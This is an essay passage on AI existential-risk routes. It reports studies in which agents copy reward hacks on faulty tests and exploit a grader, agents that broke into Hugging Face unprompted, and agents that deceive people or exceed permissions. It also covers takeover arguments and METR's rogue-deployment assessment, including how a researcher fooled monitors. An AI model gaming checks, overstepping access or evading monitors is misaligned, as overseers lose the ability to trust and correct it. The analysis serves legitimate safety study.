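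*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how far one agent's cheating influences others. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task properly. In most experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

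When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, where an automatic check had labelled each program as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If we treat cheating as the one wrong answer to a single question, error-incoherence is 0.93 for agents working alone and 0.06 for those who had seen an accepted cheat. The model's weights were the same in both cases. An error that looks like a random lapse when researchers test a model by itself can become nearly uniform once copies of the model share their work.

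Agents may have copied the cheat because its acceptance looked like permission, or because it showed them code that worked. Vaid found evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the acceptance had influenced some agents. But 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had judged the cheat, even though the reviewer had rejected nearly all of the cheats it read. Rejecting a cheat is therefore not enough to prevent copying if other agents can still read it.

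Warnings worked best early, before the record showed whether the cheat had passed. At that stage, 20% of agents cheated after an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw six neighbours' code without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. When honest agents in the network posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

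Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but agents can also start cheating on their own. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a test in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open problems. After the agents had correctly solved 37, one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get credit for the other 34. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the trick under competitive pressure.

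It is harder to tell how much agents influenced one another in the attack on Hugging Face. METR (2026) describes agents joining the attack after they found an unauthorised message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat.

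Not every model follows the group. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A team of different models might therefore make less uniform mistakes than a team of identical copies, but Vaid did not test mixed teams. Even in a mixed team, one honest member's warning may come too late.

The shared error was also short-lived in some conditions. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%, and when the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. These agents had picked up a shortcut from their neighbours, which is very different from sharing a goal that they would carry from one task to the next. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat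 would have more lasting effects if it entered agents' long-term memory or their successors' training data.

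## What a catastrophe would require

Agents that drop a shortcut when they move to a new task are unlikely to pursue one harmful goal together for months. But a catastrophe could happen without an AI system making a long plan of its own. People could supply the plan and use AI for its skill, or many smaller failures could weaken a society until an ordinary shock makes it collapse. These routes require different kinds of understanding, some of which people can supply.

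### People supply the plan

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It did not need to understand uranium or Iran, because its makers had studied the plant's equipment closely and decided in advance what the worm should do there.

An AI system could play a similar role in a much larger attack, and it would be more useful than a worm because it can do work that used to require a team of experts. It must be competent at each part of the plan, but it doesn't need a goal of its own or a model of how the parts fit together. It may not need to be very robust either, because the people running the attack can change the plan when defenders respond.

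The attackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 spent, roughly speaking, minutes of a person's time on the results of hours of Claude's work. At the rates in Anthropic's example, one person could direct about 6 to 120 agents at once, so human attention limits such an operation only loosely.

The AI needs more understanding if the plan depends on a technology that nobody has invented yet. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggested that a system might need "deep, cross-domain understanding" to be a major source of existential risk. To invent and deploy advanced nanotechnology, for example, it might have to understand scientific papers, run experiments and predict how people would behave. If people are in charge, they can predict other people's behavior themselves. Claude Mythos Preview did much of the rest when it attacked the HAWK signature scheme. But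 physical experiments are slower and harder to repeat than calculations, so its success in cryptography is weaker evidence that a model could invent a weapon.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually and under human control, as electricity did. They doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, because whether a task is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A model that writes a persuasive email, for example, cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud. In cases of misuse, a gap in the system's understanding therefore helps the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on defences that work regardless of who wrote the email, such as filters that detect suspicious messages.

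Someone can accept every premise of B and still expect AI to help people cause a catastrophe, because the people and the AI together have all the understanding that a long plan needs under B2. The best protection may be that few people want a catastrophe, and that does not depend on what AI understands.

### Failures that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, the cause is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions, such as cyberattacks, false news, mass surveillance and job losses, gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions can make one another worse. For example, people who no longer trust official information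 will cope less well when the power grid fails.

A simple model shows how a modest shock could become enough. Suppose new failures add *f* units of damage each month, and people repair a fraction *r* of whatever damage is outstanding. The damage settles at the level where repairs keep pace with new failures, which is

*f*/*r*.

If the rate of new failures, *f*, is 5 and the repair rate, *r*, is 0.1, the damage settles at 50. If society collapses when the damage reaches 120, it can survive any shock smaller than 70. If AI doubles the rate of new failures, or people make repairs half as fast, the damage settles at 100 and a shock of 20 is enough to cause collapse. If both happen, the damage rises toward 200, and society collapses without any shock.

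This model doesn't require a machine to understand or plan anything. The understanding that affects *r* is mostly people's. The staff who maintain software, hospitals and power grids need to understand them well enough to work out why something failed and how to fix it, and Dennett feared that people would lose such skills as they came to rely on machines. Software repairs are already behind because AI finds flaws much faster than maintainers fix them.

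Failures are also more dangerous when they happen together, and copies of one model tend to miss the same hazards. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. That would be the PocketOS accident on an enormous scale, and it would require no more planning. They consider it possible, but they think letting one company's product control so much is a bigger problem than the risk of an accident.

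There is good evidence that AI contributes to individual disruptions, but very little about how close these bring any society to collapse. Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the thresholds lie, and the model leaves out that people often respond to a failure by building something sturdier. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about slow, widespread harm, which they think will come mainly from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. They expect this harm to be extremely serious but probably not existential.

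If the accumulative hypothesis is right, AI could cause a catastrophe without any coherent long plan, which seems to contradict B1. Defenders of B can answer that no single system would have caused it by its own actions. That answer makes B1 compatible with the hypothesis, but it also means that B's conclusion is no reason to worry less about this kind of catastrophe.

### An AI system that takes control

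Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why losing control of a capable AI system might be worse than an ordinary accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. He expects such AI systems to have a reason to gain power by default, because power helps with almost any objective, and a system that seeks power has a reason to resist people who try to take it away. The systems he has in mind meet three conditions.

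- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

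His argument, G, has six premises.

- G1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
- G2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
- G3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
- G4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
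- G5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
- G6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

In April 2021, Carlsmith put the chance that all this would happen at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the overall chance is the product of six probabilities. If all six were equal, raising each from 61% to 68% would double the overall chance from about 5% to about 10%.

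Carlsmith's conditions include a world model by definition, and they specify what it must cover. A chess program has no strategic awareness because its model contains only the board. The theorem linking long plans to world models also suggests that a capable planner would need such a model, though it does not strictly apply to irreversible steps. None of the conditions includes consciousness. If Searle is right that a program can do what a mind does without being one, an unconscious system could meet all three.

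The system would also need a fairly accurate idea of its own chances. Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI will attempt a takeover only if it sees some realistic chance of success, and that it judges its chances reasonably well. A system with a poor model of people might overestimate its chances and try too early. It would probably fail, perhaps after doing a lot of damage, and people would have a warning.

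### Few attempts against people who adapt

A sceptic can accept Carlsmith's definitions and still argue that training will not produce a system capable of a takeover. A good argument of this kind depends on whether the system would be robustly competent rather than whether it would be conscious.

- H1. To take control, a system would have to succeed in conditions that nobody has met before, against people who adapt to what it does.
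- H2. Success in such conditions requires robust competence.
- H3. A system can get robust competence only from many attempts in similar conditions, or from an explanatory grasp that carries over from other conditions.
- H4. A takeover allows few attempts.
- H5. AI systems lack the explanatory grasp.
- H6. So AI systems cannot take control.

A sceptic can argue that people could defeat a hostile AI system by exploiting its weaknesses. This argument has an advantage over the argument that AI agents lack good world models, because it can be sound even if their world models are good. The Go program KataGo had a perfect model of the board and still lost to an opponent that looked for its weaknesses. People fighting a hostile system would have strong reason to do the same.

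The number of attempts matters less than how much people learn from each one. Suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure teaches people enough to multiply the next attempt's chance by *s*. However many attempts there are, the total chance of success is at most

*p* + *ps* + *ps*² + … = *p*/(1 − *s*).

Suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000. If people learn nothing from failures, *s* is 1, and a system that keeps trying will almost certainly succeed eventually. If each failure halves the chance that the next attempt succeeds, the total chance of success is at most 0.2%, however many attempts the system makes. If each failure reduces the next attempt's chance by only 1%, the limit is 10%. A system that fails often is therefore safe only if people notice its failures and respond to them.

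Saba denies that a language model could get through even one attempt, because it could not tell when it had achieved a subgoal. Agents' success at long programming projects refutes this for software, but many subgoals of a takeover would concern what people believe. An agent cannot run a command to check whether an administrator has become suspicious. It would have to infer this from the administrator's behavior, and the administrator might be hiding any suspicion. Saba's objection is much stronger here, but it now concerns how well the agent models people. He also argues that a system must have beliefs, desires and intentions to be dangerous, but the reply to Searle's argument applies to this claim too.

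Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a system without common sense would get the opportunity to cause a catastrophe. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. They therefore think the scenario in which an AI turns the world into paperclips depends on dubious assumptions about how organisations adopt technology. In open-ended situations, they expect agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous.

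This argument is a good reply to the fear of a powerful system that takes its instructions too literally. It is less convincing about a system that understands people well, because such a system could pass the early tests regardless of how it would behave later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat this as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and protect important targets in several ways at once.

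So their case depends on what people do. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They want to stop capable systems from acquiring power, for example by giving each system only the access it needs and making its actions reversible. These are sensible precautions, and PocketOS had neither when its agent deleted the database. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, although armed forces may give a system power on purpose.

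*AI is not normal technology* disputes the historical comparison, arguing that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That prediction looks less secure after a later experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned that small donations to charity reveal little about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous, so the experiment does not refute the prediction.

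Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. More measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison also supports Carlsmith's argument, because a 2% chance was enough to make astronomers keep measuring.

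### Ways around the problem

Defenders of G can question H4, because a system can practise parts of a takeover separately. But it can't rehearse how governments and companies would respond to an actual takeover. Suppose a plan has ten stages, and practice raises the chance of success at each of eight stages to 99%. If the other two have a 10% chance each, the whole plan has about a 0.9% chance of success. More practice at the eight stages could raise this to at most 1%.

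The conditions may also be less new than H1 implies. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses historical cases to argue that fears about superintelligence follow familiar patterns. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men, much as Hernán Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma in 1519. Language models have been trained on accounts of both events, and of many coups and frauds.

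A system using a known strategy would need fewer attempts, but it would still need judgment. The Spanish conquests depended on local allies and epidemics, and Pizarro had to judge how the Inca court would react to him. Defenders can also study these histories. The conquests show that a small group of people can defeat a much larger society, but not that a system lacking their judgment could do the same.

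The most troubling reply is that the defences might be weak. H2 assumes that people resist effectively, but they may fail to notice what is happening, disagree about what to do, or find the system too useful to switch off. A fragile system can then succeed. Even if its errors vary from run to run, one successful run may be enough. G5 also concerns the combined effect of many systems, so no single system has to overcome everyone.

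H5 is harder to assess. Mythos showed some explanatory understanding in its attack on HAWK, but a takeover would require a similar understanding of people and institutions, where explanations are much harder to check.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

The most direct evidence about takeover comes from METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises an assessment of the best agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about their use. METR considered whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission.

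METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small rogue operation, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. As of early 2026, the companies' defences were therefore strong enough for the agents they had, provided that the companies were actively looking for such operations.

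The agents' strengths and weaknesses fit argument H well. When progress was easy to check, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as recreating complex programs without seeing the original code. They did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or a model of an adversary. These are the abilities a system would need most against people who adapt. Modelling other actors was also on McAleese's 2022 list, and it seems to have improved more slowly than reading papers or testing ideas.

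The evidence about motives is mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The agents may not have wanted such power, or they may not have seen what they could do with it. If they lacked only that awareness, a better world model could make them more dangerous.

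METR also tested the defences by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a rogue AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The best models of early 2026 had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a monitor could read the equivalent of those notes. This protection will weaken if models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning.

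METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. At the pace METR has since measured, time horizons grew nearly fivefold between mid-March and mid-November 2026. But time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, and no comparable measure exists for stealth or strategic judgment. Agents are clearly getting better at the parts of a takeover that resemble programming, but how quickly they are improving at the rest is much less certain.

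According to OpenAI (2026), its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, although nobody had directed them to, and Hugging Face detected and stopped them. The incident is better evidence than any benchmark result that agents can carry out a complex attack on their own initiative, but it is weak evidence that they could take control of a society, because their goal was only to do well on the test and Hugging Face stopped them.

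The formula for repeated attempts suggests that what people learn from such a failure may matter more than the failure itself. In Forlini (2026), *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology urges OpenAI to share far more about the case, "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it".

| Route | Understanding required, and from whom | Evidence that systems have it |
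|---|---|---|
| People supply the plan | From AI, competence at each part, and some explanatory grasp if the plan needs new science. From people, a world model that covers the whole plan. | Strong for much software work and some cryptography. Weaker for physical experiments. |
| Failures add up | None from AI. From people, enough explanatory grasp to find and repair the damage. | AI needs none, and agents already cause accidents. Nobody has measured how close such failures bring a society to collapse. |
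| An AI system takes control | From AI, a world model that covers people and power, and robust competence unless the defences are weak. No conscious understanding, if an unconscious program can do what a mind does. | Agents complete long tasks when progress is easy to check. In early 2026, METR found them significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries. |
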